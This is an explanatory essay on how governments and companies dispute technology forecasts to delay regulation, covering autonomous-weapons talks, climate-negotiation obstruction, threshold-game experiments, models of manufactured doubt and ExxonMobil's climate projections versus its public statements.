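# Disputing capability forecasts as a way to delay international regulation of technology

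## How disputing a forecast can delay an agreement

International agreements on technology often rest on capability forecasts, which are claims about what a technology will be able to do, by when, or how much harm it could cause. Governments negotiating over ozone-depleting chemicals, greenhouse gases, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, biotechnology and advanced AI have all faced decisions about rules before they could see the full damage. A government or company that does not want a rule can oppose it openly, or it can argue that the danger is too distant, uncertain or poorly defined to regulate yet and ask for more study. Sometimes that argument is correct, but other negotiators have trouble telling sincere doubt from stalling because both are expressed in much the same words.

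In August 2021, for example, diplomats met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. They met under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The chair had drafted a paragraph acknowledging that the data behind algorithms can carry racial and gender bias, and that this can affect compliance with international law. India, Russia and the United States opposed including it, mainly arguing that too little information existed and the group needed to discuss the matter further. Australia, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom were more cautious but also wanted more study. The Palestinian delegation asked whether the states waiting for "more studies" would stop developing the weapons until they had them. Acheson (2021) recorded the exchange in *Disrupting denialism*,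 written for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a ban, and interpreted the requests for study as a way to buy time.

That reading fits Russia better than France. France wanted more study of bias, but its diplomats also complained about Russia. The Russian delegation said that the group had not discussed certain issues enough to agree on them, yet it opposed new mechanisms for bringing in the missing information. On Acheson's account, only Russia resisted the means of getting the evidence that both countries had asked for.

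Delay by dispute means contesting a forecast or a definition so that governments put off a decision on a rule. A common form is the "too early" argument, that a rule is premature because the technology does not exist or nobody understands it. The doubts may be honest or dishonest. A party argues in bad faith when it tries to prevent agreement with an argument that it does not believe, or that it would not drop if someone answered it. Depledge (2008), in *Striving for No*, observed that scholars of international relations often assume that negotiators want a deal, when a delegation may be taking part in order to obstruct one. Such a delegation may believe the doubts it raises, but it is still arguing in bad faith if it would keep obstructing after they were answered.

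### What a party can dispute

Quarrels over forecasts tend to mix four questions, and different evidence bears on each.

One kind of dispute is about when a capability will arrive. States developing autonomous weapons, including Russia in a 2017 working paper, have argued that such weapons do not yet exist. Prototypes, test results and the track record of earlier forecasts are all evidence for judging such a claim, and it eventually becomes clear who was right.

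Parties can agree on when a technology will arrive and still disagree about how much harm it will do. In the 2021 talks, India argued that correct programming could remove bias from the data, while Panama said that the harms of biased algorithms were neither abstract nor theoretical. Evidence from related uses, such as policing, helps, but someone has to argue that it also applies to a battlefield.

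A dispute about what counts as the technology or the harm is harder to settle because no measurement can settle it. Most governments in the climate talks use "adaptation" to mean protecting people from extreme weather and rising seas, while Saudi Arabia uses it to mean adjusting its economy to a world that burns less oil (Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts, 2023, *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism*). Negotiators have to choose a meaning, and they often do so through a working definition, a provisional statement of what a rule would cover, which lets talks proceed before they agree on the final wording.

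Finally, a party can doubt that anyone would notice a breach. Verifying compliance is difficult when a forbidden system looks like a permitted one. A drone that needs an operator's approval to fire may differ only in software from one that does not, so an inspector would learn little from examining the airframe. A state can accept the forecast in full and still refuse a rule because it expects to comply while a rival cheats. Delay does little to resolve this objection unless somebody uses the time to develop ways of checking.

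Separating the questions matters because a delegation that loses on one can move to another. Once the weapon exists, the delegation can dispute whether it is dangerous, and then what "autonomous" means. Each new dispute can take another year of meetings.

Climate projections forecast harm rather than capability, since nobody disputes what a coal plant can do. Climate is still the most useful comparison for the other technologies because researchers have documented three decades of climate negotiations in more detail than any other case.

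### How one party's doubt becomes a veto

Under a consensus rule, the chair presents a text and it passes if no one present objects, so any one state can block a decision. Depledge and colleagues call consensus a fuzzy concept, distinct from unanimity, and say that in the climate talks it takes perhaps two or three countries to stop a decision in practice. In the CCW, which 128 countries have ratified, one country is enough, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The climate talks never adopted a voting rule, because Saudi Arabia and its allies among the oil exporters refused one in the early 1990s.

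The voting rule determines whose forecast counts. Suppose each state favours a measure if it estimates that the chance of serious harm is above a certain level. Under majority voting, the measure passes if the middle state's estimate is above that level, but under consensus even the lowest estimate must be, so the most sceptical state decides the outcome. A large membership makes consensus harder to reach even if all doubts are honest. If each of 128 states had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a text, the chance of no objections would be 0.99 to the power of 128, or about 28%.

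The CCW's review conference in November 2026 showed how these conditions weaken a text. Løvold (2026) describes the last days of drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still offered to "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The conference ended with two more years of talks towards an instrument of unsettled legal status. Løvold's newsletter is published by Lex International, which advocates a treaty, and some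 of this account comes from hallway reports of a closed meeting. According to ABC News, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the same result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty.

Russia's delegation head reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. A government can therefore veto an agreement without disputing a forecast, but disputing one gives it a respectable reason. A government that expects to lead in a technology may privately agree about the danger but reject the rule because it would hurt that government more than others. Admitting this would invite pressure and demands for compensation, so the government can say instead that the science is immature, and others are then likely to propose a workshop. Other governments that oppose the agreement can stay silent and let the objector block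 it, as Depledge and colleagues describe in the climate talks. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they wanted the agreement.

A serious argument for requiring consensus is that if the states building autonomous weapons refuse to join a treaty on them, it will bind mostly states that were not going to build them. Acheson replies that the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions began outside consensus forums, and that a ban can shape industry guidelines and economic incentives even where the weapon's developers reject it. De Pryck, Viola and colleagues (2025), in *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, found that states formally have equal veto power but cannot use it equally in practice, because low-income states send small delegations, which struggle to cover parallel meetings or to stay effective when talks run into the night.

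De Pryck and colleagues separate two kinds of obstruction. In procedural obstruction, delegates use the negotiating process to cause delay by raising points of order, taking up chairing positions, or refusing to let one agenda item move until another does. In substantive obstruction (their word is "substantial"), delegates keep an issue off the agenda or change how others frame, scope and define it. Disputing evidence to cause delay is mainly substantive, but delegates can combine the two by citing doubt about the evidence as a reason to schedule another meeting, then using procedural objections to stop that meeting from resolving the doubt. Oil exporters are not the only countries that obstruct talks. For years industrialised countries held back climate talks on adaptation by asserting that scientists could not yet attribute particular impacts to climate change and calling for further studies.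 In 2005 governments sent the issue to a work programme, which De Pryck and colleagues regard as a common way to replace a decision with years of discussion. They also caution that deliberate obstruction is only one cause of slow climate action.

### When the disputed number matters

Parties can often agree to act while they disagree about a forecast. A simple decision rule shows when. Let p be the probability that the harm occurs if there is no rule, H the size of the harm, and C the cost of acting, which includes the benefits that people forgo because of the rule. Acting is worthwhile if

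p × H > C.

Suppose C is 1 and H is 50, measured in the same unit. Acting is then worthwhile whenever p is above 1/50, or 2%. If one delegation puts p at 5% and another at 40%, the first expects the rule to avert 2.5 units of harm and the second expects it to avert 20. Both figures exceed the cost of 1. The disagreement about p should not delay the decision, because acting is worthwhile at every value in the disputed range.

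The same arithmetic shows which disputes do matter. If H is 10 instead of 50, action is worthwhile only above 10%, which lies between the two estimates, so the delegations have a reason to find out who is right. The inequality also assumes that the rule prevents all of the harm. If it would prevent only a quarter, the benefit falls to p × H ÷ 4, and with H back at 50 the threshold rises from 2% to 8%. The delegate who believes 5% can then reasonably reject the rule. Doubts about definitions and verification therefore affect the decision even if everyone accepts the danger, since a rule with a bad definition or no inspections prevents less harm.

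Each state also has its own H and C. A country with a large industry at stake may face a cost of 10 where its neighbours face 1, which puts its threshold at 20%. Its refusal could be rational, and in that case it would be more productive to discuss who bears the cost, because arguing about the forecast will not resolve the disagreement.

### The case for waiting

The inequality compares acting now with never acting. Usually it is also possible to wait, learn something and then decide. "Option value" is economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the argument in 1974, using the example of natural land that developers could not restore after building on it.

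With C at 1, H at 50 and p at 5%, a government that acts now bears a certain cost of 1. Suppose that by waiting two years it would learn for sure whether the danger is real, and would adopt the rule only if it is. Waiting then has an expected cost of only 0.05, provided that the rule is still available and the harm has not happened first. If d is the chance of being too late, the expected cost of waiting becomes (1 − d) × 0.05 + d × 2.5, which stays below 1 as long as d is under about 39%. If p is 40%, d has to be under about 3%. So although the rule is worth having whether p is 5% or 40%, the dispute over p can decide whether to adopt it this year. The possible benefit of waiting to learn more is the best argument that honest sceptics have, and supporters of early rules often ignore it.

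The case for waiting depends on getting an answer. If governments know no more after two years than before, they have risked acting too late and gained nothing. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, gives a reason to expect this. Using the cases of climate change, genetically modified foods and nuclear waste, he argued that technical means do not resolve political controversies with technical underpinnings, partly because science supplies each side with its own legitimate facts. If that is right, a promise to decide "when the science is clearer" may delay a decision indefinitely, even when the people making it are sincere.

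A second honest reason for caution is that a bad rule can last. Negotiators who define a technology by its present form may forbid harmless uses and fail to cover a dangerous version that engineers build later. If amending the treaty requires consensus, one state that benefits from the mistake can block a correction. A weak agreement can also use up the political attention that a better one would have needed.

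The dilemma underlying these disputes is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course easily, but they know too little about its effects to say how they should. By the time they know, companies, armies and consumers depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. In negotiations, sceptics tend to stress the early ignorance, while campaigners stress the later entrenchment, as when they urge governments to act on AI weapons before these become too common to regulate easily. Collingridge himself favoured decisions that people can easily correct. For treaties, that points to narrow first steps and rules with review dates, so negotiators seldom have to choose between a permanent ban and no rules at all.

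### Six signs of bad faith

There are good, honest reasons to wait, so an observer cannot judge motive from a request for delay alone and has to look at the conduct around it. The six signs below draw partly on published work, including Depledge's examination of what evidence justifies calling a state an obstructionist. The list as a whole and most of the innocent explanations are inferences from how a sincere doubter ought to behave. No sign is conclusive alone. Several together are stronger evidence, though weaker than they seem if a single cause, such as military secrecy, could have produced them all.

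1. The party's private knowledge contradicts its public claim. This is the most direct evidence of disbelief, and it usually surfaces decades late, through archives, leaks or lawsuits. The innocent explanation is that large organisations contain many opinions. A memo from one research team may never have persuaded, or even reached, the people who spoke in public, so it matters who read it and what they did next.

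2. The objection changes once someone answers it. Saudi Arabia's case in the climate talks moved over three decades from compensation for lost oil revenue to the promotion of carbon capture, and Depledge and colleagues argue that the aim of slowing the talks stayed the same throughout. But evidence and proposals change too, and a careful critic will have new objections to a new text. One can test for the difference by asking the party in advance what finding would satisfy it. A refusal to name any is more telling than the later change of subject.

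3. Harms must meet a higher standard of proof than benefits. Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008), in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*, described the demand for certainty as an effective political and economic tactic. Most scientific findings are probabilistic, so an opponent who can stop regulators from acting until the case is unambiguous can defeat or postpone most regulations, often for decades. Their survey of past controversies was exploratory and does not establish how common the tactic is. Acheson found the uneven standard in the arguments of states developing autonomous weapons: the weapons do not exist, so nobody can know their risks, and yet their benefits are certain enough to justify building them. (That is a critic's composite of several governments' positions, and no single delegation need have held all of it.) An uneven standard can have a legitimate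 source, because the law places the burden of proof differently in different fields. Freudenburg, in *SCAMming environmental policy*, tells of a US task force that in December 2004 recommended keeping imports of prescription drugs from Canada illegal because it "could not be sure" they were safe. A day later the US Forest Service, unable to be sure that logging would harm the environment, dropped a requirement for environmental impact statements in forest plans. These were separate agencies with separate duties, so the contrast does not convict either of dishonesty. It does show that the same uncertainty can support a prohibition or a permission, depending on who has to prove what.

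4. The party refuses measures that would cost it little if its claim were true. Palestine's question in 2021 was a test of this kind, and so is the offer of a conditional commitment, a promise to take a set measure if a stated event or test result occurs. Suppose a government puts the chance that a weapon will appear within ten years at 1%, and that a promise not to field it would cost 10 units if it did appear. By the government's own forecast the promise costs a tenth of a unit. If it still refuses, then it may think the weapon likelier than it admits. It may also fear setting a precedent, doubt that its rivals would keep the same promise, or object to the inspections that come attached.

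5. The party blocks the research that would settle the matter. Option value comes entirely from learning, so somebody who asks for time and prevents the learning has removed the reason for giving it. France's complaint about Russia was of this sort, and Depledge and colleagues report that Saudi delegates blocked workshops and technical studies in the climate talks. A party can have decent grounds for opposing a particular study, however. The proposed panel may be unbalanced, the data may expose military secrets, or a small delegation may be unable to staff another set of meetings. A sincere doubter in that position would be expected to propose some other way of finding out.

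6. The party invests in what it calls remote. Heavy spending on a technology sits badly with the claim that it is too distant to regulate. The spending may be a hedge, though: a ministry or company can rationally back a long shot because the prize would be large, or because it fears that a rival will get there first. This clears the party of lying about the odds, but it weakens the "too early" argument all the same. If a 5% chance of success is enough to justify paying for development, because p multiplied by the prize exceeds the cost, then a 5% chance of harm can be enough to justify paying for a rule.

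## Experiments on cooperation when the danger point is uncertain

Doubt can weaken an agreement even if nobody uses a veto, because it changes what each party gains by doing its share. Economists study this effect with threshold games, in which group members pay into a common fund and all risk losing money if the fund falls short of a target. The target stands for a danger point, such as the greenhouse gas concentration at which an ice sheet begins to collapse. In laboratory experiments, uncertainty about where the danger point lies, called threshold uncertainty, has usually harmed cooperation much more than uncertainty about how bad the loss would be.

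Milinski and colleagues (2008) ran an early version, described in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Groups of six students played ten rounds. Each student had €40 and could pay in €0, €2 or €4 per round, and the group had to collect €120. If it failed, the players faced a 90%, 50% or 10% risk, depending on the treatment, of losing whatever they had kept. Five of ten groups reached the target at a 90% risk, one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%. A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept the other €20 if the group reached the target. One who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 at a 90% risk but €36 at a 10% risk, so the failures at 10% were reasonable. The groups that failed at 90% did so because they didn't coordinate, since all their members would have done better by reaching the target.

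All of Milinski's players knew the target their group had to reach. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared groups that knew the target with groups that did not. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and split them into groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four treatments. Each player had €11 to buy poker chips for the common fund, enough for ten chips at 10 cents and ten at €1. Each also had €20 that could not be spent on chips, so that nobody would lose money overall. Every chip in the fund paid 5 cents to each player, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

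When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the other two a single player gave far less than promised. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the loss was fixed at €15 but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, no group avoided it. Nine groups contributed too little to reduce their chance of loss, and the tenth reduced its chance only to 93%. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, all ten groups failed again. The groups that did not know the threshold proposed higher targets on average than those that did (166 chips against 152) but contributed about half as much (77 against 151).

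### Why one more chip stops being worth its price

Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players have put in 135. The tenth player's 15 chips cost €6 and return 75 cents, a net cost of €5.25, but without them the group misses the threshold and the player loses €15. The tenth player is pivotal, meaning that this one contribution decides the outcome, and does better by contributing. Every other player is in the same position. If nobody else contributes, however, one player cannot reach 150 alone and has no reason to try. Both outcomes are stable, and pledges help a group settle on the better one.

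The same calculation explains why uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. A fair share is worth paying if the loss exceeds €5.25, and every value in the range from €10 to €20 does. As noted earlier, a dispute over a number matters only if the disputed range includes the level at which action becomes worthwhile. If the range had been €0 to €10, the expected loss would have been €5, too little to justify paying. Sceptics can therefore still stop cooperation by persuading people that the harm is small or improbable, as Milinski's 10% treatment suggests.

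When the threshold is uncertain, it is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range of R chips, and each player loses L if the group misses it. Within that range, one more chip raises the chance of safety by 1/R and so lowers each player's expected loss by L/R. If L is €15 and R is 100, that is 15 cents. The chip also returns 5 cents to each player. An expensive chip costs €1, so its buyer ends up 80 cents worse off, but the ten players together end up €1 better off after paying for it.

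Even a group that starts with full cooperation has trouble sustaining it. If all ten players give all 20 chips, the fund holds 200 and the group is safe. A player who keeps back the ten expensive chips saves €10, forgoes 50 cents in returns and adds 10 percentage points to the risk of losing €15, which costs €1.50 on average. That player gains €8, while the other nine lose €18 between them. Once everyone does the same, the fund holds only the 100 cheap chips, which is the bottom of the range and gives the group no protection. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by holding back and all do worse as a result.

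Let c be the price of a dear chip and b its return to the buyer. Buying is worthwhile for an individual if L/R + b is at least c, or

R ≤ L / (c − b) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips.

Restoring cooperation would therefore require narrowing the range from 100 chips to fewer than 16, about a tenth of the average threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested that prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by adding three narrower ranges to two of their earlier treatments, keeping the average threshold at 150.

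| Possible thresholds (chips) | Width, R | Fall in a player's expected loss per chip, L/R | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average group contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | none until the chip that reaches 150, then €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 | 55% |
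| 135–165 | 30 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between a width of 10 and a width of 20, as the formula predicts. In the 145–155 treatment, the six groups that were not certain to escape still had a chance of between 30% and 80%, whereas no group in the 140–160 treatment contributed even 140. With ten groups per treatment, the difference between eight successes and four could be chance. The theory was less accurate about amounts, since it predicts that players will contribute nothing once R exceeds 15.8, and they contributed a good deal. Many bought just their ten cheap chips, each of which costs its owner a net 5 cents and pays 50 cents to the group.

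### Widening the range on purpose

These results suggest that a party could undo cooperation without denying the danger. Widening the threshold's range from 145–155 to 140–160 changes neither the average estimate of the threshold nor the size of the loss, but it halves the value of an expensive chip to its buyer. A delegation could accept the best estimate of the danger point and argue only that scientists have understated the margin of error. This is often true, so the argument is hard to rebut.

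The formula also implies that the tactic should fail when the harm is large enough relative to the cost of preventing it, because cooperation can then survive more uncertainty about the threshold. If the loss in the Magdeburg game had been €95 instead of €15, an expensive chip would have been worth buying even with a range of 100. The figure of 15.8 also assumes that all values in the range are equally likely. If people think some values are more likely than others, an extra unit near those values reduces the expected loss by more than L/R.

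In a larger experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 participants play in groups of five over ten rounds. Each player started with 40 tokens and lost 90% of what remained if the group missed the threshold. When the threshold averaged 150 tokens, groups that knew only that it lay between 100 and 200 contributed significantly less than groups that knew it exactly. When it averaged 100, a range of 50 to 150 made no significant difference. The higher average required three-quarters of the players' tokens and the lower one required half, so uncertainty may reduce contributions most when the group already has to contribute a large share. Earlier experiments had found an effect at the lower average too, but this one, with 25 groups per treatment, did not reproduce it.

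Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an earlier game in which the experimenters narrowed the range halfway through. Reducing its width by 70% had no effect, but reducing it by 90% more than doubled the chance of avoiding the loss compared with groups that received no warning. Scientific progress may therefore have no effect on a negotiation until it reduces the uncertainty past a certain point. In the newer game, the mid-game warning narrowed the range and also revealed that the players would need to contribute more than they had expected. Contributions rose sharply, but their total was not significantly higher than in groups that had faced the wide range around the higher threshold from the start. Players could give at most four tokens a round, which limited how far they could make up for low contributions early in the game.

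Even an uncertain danger point may encourage cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold. The case is weaker outside the laboratory. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that real tipping points are too uncertain, and seem too abstract, to be effective for triggering action or setting goals.

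These games differ greatly from diplomacy. The Magdeburg students were anonymous, played once for real money, and could lose at most €20. Governments know one another, meet for decades, and can offer money or threaten trade restrictions. They also differ in what they could lose and how much a rule would burden them, whereas the students all faced the same payoffs by design. Most importantly, the experimenters set the uncertainty and described it truthfully, and nobody involved had an interest in exaggerating the range.

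### Models of manufactured doubt

Formal models fill part of that gap by including someone who profits from doubt. *Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015) models an industry whose pollution may or may not be harmful. Scientists revise their estimate of the harm as studies come in, and the industry can pay for reports that find no harm. Citizens treat those reports as if they were independent science, and the government regulates according to what citizens believe.

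Suppose that a study is right two times out of three. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, each extra report of "no harm" halves the odds that the pollution is harmful. If scientists are 80% sure of harm, the odds are 4 to 1. Four industry reports reduce the odds to 1 to 4, so citizens put the chance of harm at 20%. If scientists become 94% sure, the odds are about 16 to 1, and the industry needs six reports to hold citizens at 20%.

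Bramoullé and Orset model how a profit-maximising industry would try to reassure the public. While scientists think harm is unlikely, the industry publishes no reports. As scientists become more convinced of harm, it spends more and more to hold public belief at a chosen level. At a critical point the reports cost more than lenient regulation is worth, and the industry abruptly stops. Spending on reassurance that rises with the evidence is suspicious, because a sincere doubter would be expected to become less doubtful. A sudden change of position need not mean that anyone has been persuaded. The model also implies that a government that follows public opinion may fund more science because the results give the industry a better chance to reassure people. An independent funding agency reduces the resulting losses. All of these results assume that citizens don't discount the industry's reports,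 but they might if they knew who had paid for them.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the tobacco industry's methods and finds that a propagandist can mislead policymakers without fabricating results. In the model, simulated scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Policymakers begin sceptical of the new treatment and learn from some of the scientists. The propagandist reads every result and forwards only those that make the new treatment look worse. These results are genuine, and the policymakers revise their beliefs correctly except that they don't account for the selection.

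If the new treatment works 55% of the time, about 26% of trials with ten patients will show fewer than five successes. With 20 scientists running such trials, the propagandist has about five misleading results to forward in every round. In simulations with those numbers, the scientists reached the correct conclusion while the policymakers became convinced of the opposite. The effect on policymakers was weaker when they listened to more scientists. Larger trials produce fewer misleading results, with the share falling to about 13% with 100 patients and below 0.1% with 1,000. Adding scientists does not necessarily help, because if each policymaker still listens to the same number, the additional studies mainly give the propagandist more to choose from.

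A propagandist who pays for research and publishes selectively does best by splitting the research into the smallest possible studies. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result from each side in every round, policymakers were slower to accept the better treatment, even though the journalist did not intend to deceive them. The most troubling result for negotiations is that a longer scientific debate leaves policymakers further from the truth when the propagandist's influence outweighs the scientists', so postponing a decision until the experts agree can make the decision worse. Under a consensus rule, a propagandist would need to mislead only one government to block an agreement.

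Attacks can also target the people who present the evidence. *Merchants of doubt*, an article on corporate lobbying, models industry-backed groups that attack the credibility of campaigning organisations instead of their findings. The tactic works in the model because acting has a fixed cost for the policymaker, so doubt about an organisation only has to lower the expected benefit of acting below that cost.

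### Adding someone who misleads

*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) simulates a threshold game with false reports about the threshold. A hundred players belonged to overlapping groups of eight, and some paid to learn the true threshold and passed it on. Random errors in the messages did not reduce the groups' success, but sources that always reported a threshold of zero did, and they were up to three times as damaging at the best-connected points of the network. Players who paid for the truth limited the spread of the false reports, and cooperation recovered after the researchers removed the sources. The result for random errors does not contradict the Magdeburg results. The simulated players contributed whenever the reported threshold was high enough, so uncertainty could not make them hold back.

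Human players seem to value the chance to learn where an uncertain threshold lies. Fernández Domingos and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment by Xu and Stangenberg in which participants could buy private, exact information about the threshold. Groups reached it more often when they had this option, and more often still when players could see who had bought the information.

None of these experiments gave a human player both a motive and a means to mislead the others about the danger point. The nearest test comes from prediction markets, where traders bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan asked participants acting as managers to make decisions using prices that some traders might be trying to manipulate. The managers made too little use of the information in the prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion led them to choose worse policies even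 when nobody had manipulated the market. A charge of bad faith can therefore lead officials to discount a sound forecast, doing some of the same damage as actual bad faith.

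## Oil companies' climate forecasts and their public doubts

Models of manufactured doubt assume that an industry has more evidence than it shares. Outsiders can rarely check this because companies' internal forecasts usually stay private, but Exxon's became public. In 2015 journalists uncovered memos in which the company's scientists had warned managers about global warming since the late 1970s. ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, then published some of the memos and a list of its research papers. Historians could then compare the forecasts with the company's advertisements and with the temperatures that followed.

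### How accurate the forecasts were

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers and found 16 projections of future temperature, in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. ExxonMobil scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic co-authors, and took the other four from outside research. The 16 projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 ± 0.03°C for 18 academic and government projections from about the same period.

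The researchers compared each projection with observed temperatures from its publication until 2019, or until the projection ended if that was earlier. They called a projection consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed temperatures included zero. Ten of the 16 projections, or 63%, were consistent. Some of the 16 came from a single graph that showed several emissions scenarios, and counting each graph or table once gives ten of 12, or 83%. A second test measured how much warming a model produced for a given change in the planet's energy balance, which separates the climate physics from guesses about future emissions. Under either count, 75% passed this test.

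They also gave each projection a skill score, which measures how much better it did than a forecast of no change at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of forecasting no change).

The error here is the root-mean-square error, found by squaring the yearly errors, averaging them and taking the square root. If the world warms steadily by 0.20°C per decade, a projection of 0.25°C has a quarter of the error of a forecast of no change, so it scores 75%. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one of 0.50°C scores −50%, which is worse than a forecast of no change. The company's own models averaged 72 ± 6%, and all 16 projections averaged 67 ± 7%. The earliest, from 1977, predicted so much warming that it scored −22%.

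A forecast of no change is easy to beat in a warming world, so it is more useful to compare Exxon's projections with those of other scientists. The independent projections scored 69% on average, about the same as Exxon's. Exxon was not hiding a better forecast than other scientists had, and its own scientists published much of their work. The projection with the highest score, 99%, appeared in a peer-reviewed publication in 1985.

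Company scientists also estimated when people would be able to distinguish human-caused warming from natural variation. Ten internal reports and one paper, written between 1979 and 1985, gave a median date of 2000 ± 5 years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence. Five company studies estimated how much carbon the world could still emit while keeping warming within limits such as 2°C. Their estimates for 2015 to 2100 ran from 251 to 716 billion tonnes, about twice as wide as the modern range of 442 to 651 billion.

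An accurate forecast does not show that the forecaster was confident. Supran and colleagues argue that Exxon's scientists did not stress uncertainty, and they give a margin of ±21% for Exxon's projections, compared with ±16% for independent projections. But that margin describes the average of the projections, and individual scientists were less precise. A 1982 internal report estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C, and stated that no unambiguous evidence of warming yet existed. The scientists were unsure how much the planet would warm, but according to Supran and colleagues they never suggested that warming would not occur.

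### What the company told the public

According to a 1988 Exxon memo, the company's public position was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". In 2004, the company claimed in an advertisement that scientific uncertainties still limited objective judgements about the human role in recent warming, although Exxon's scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would be detectable by 2000. In 2015, Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. A graph that Exxon produced in 1982 showed a difference of 1.3°C between those two concentrations.

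These statements conflict with private knowledge, the first sign of bad faith, unless the people who made them had never seen the research. It is hard to believe that Exxon as a whole was unaware of it. One of its scientists briefed the corporation's management committee on the greenhouse effect in 1977. The corporate planning department ran the forecasting work that produced the 1982 graph, and the briefing that contained the graph circulated widely among managers.

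A large company makes thousands of statements, so individual quotations can mislead. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) therefore classified 187 documents: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications and 36 *New York Times* "advertorials", which are paid advertisements written like opinion articles. One researcher coded every document by whether it accepted or doubted that warming was real and human-caused. The other independently coded a random sample of 36 documents, and they agreed on 93% of the classified passages. They treated doubt that warming was happening as reasonable until 1990 and doubt that humans were causing it as reasonable until 1995, the years in which, by their account, the IPCC reached each conclusion.

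Among documents that took a position on human-caused warming, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents accepted it. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. Each paper probably had tens to hundreds of readers, while the advertorials potentially had millions.

The contrast with the internal documents is weaker than it looks from these percentages, because most of those documents are older than the advertorials. Only four of the 20 that took a position date from 1989 to 2004, when the advertorials ran. A manager could in principle have lost confidence in the early memos by then. The peer-reviewed papers are better evidence, because company scientists kept publishing them throughout that period. In 2004, one paper treated human carbon emissions as a contributor to warming, and another discussed storing carbon dioxide to limit climate change.

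The internal documents also expressed less certainty about how bad warming would be. Of the 17 that took a position on its impacts, six acknowledged that the impacts could be serious and eight both acknowledged and doubted this. ExxonMobil could so have argued honestly that the harm was uncertain and that addressing it would be expensive. Its scientists' work gave it much less basis for suggesting that the warming might not be happening or might be natural.

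From 2005 the advertorials mostly stopped disputing the cause of warming. They discussed energy efficiency and the "risks" of climate change, but almost none stated outright that humans were responsible. ExxonMobil did not announce that it had changed its position. Bramoullé and Orset's model predicts a similar retreat once reassuring the public costs more than it gains, although a company that had gradually accepted the science might behave the same way.

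### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil's first defence was that it had never suppressed its research. It pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles and invited people to read the documents and make up their own minds. Supran and Oreskes accept that the company published its science but accuse it of telling the public something different.

Swarup (2020), a vice-president of the company, gave a more detailed answer in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, objecting that the study covered fewer than 3% of the available advertorials. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, replied that most of the others were about different subjects. They also searched for more and found 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, 28 of which expressed doubt.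 The larger sample reduced the share of advertorials expressing doubt from 81% to 72%, which leaves a wide gap.

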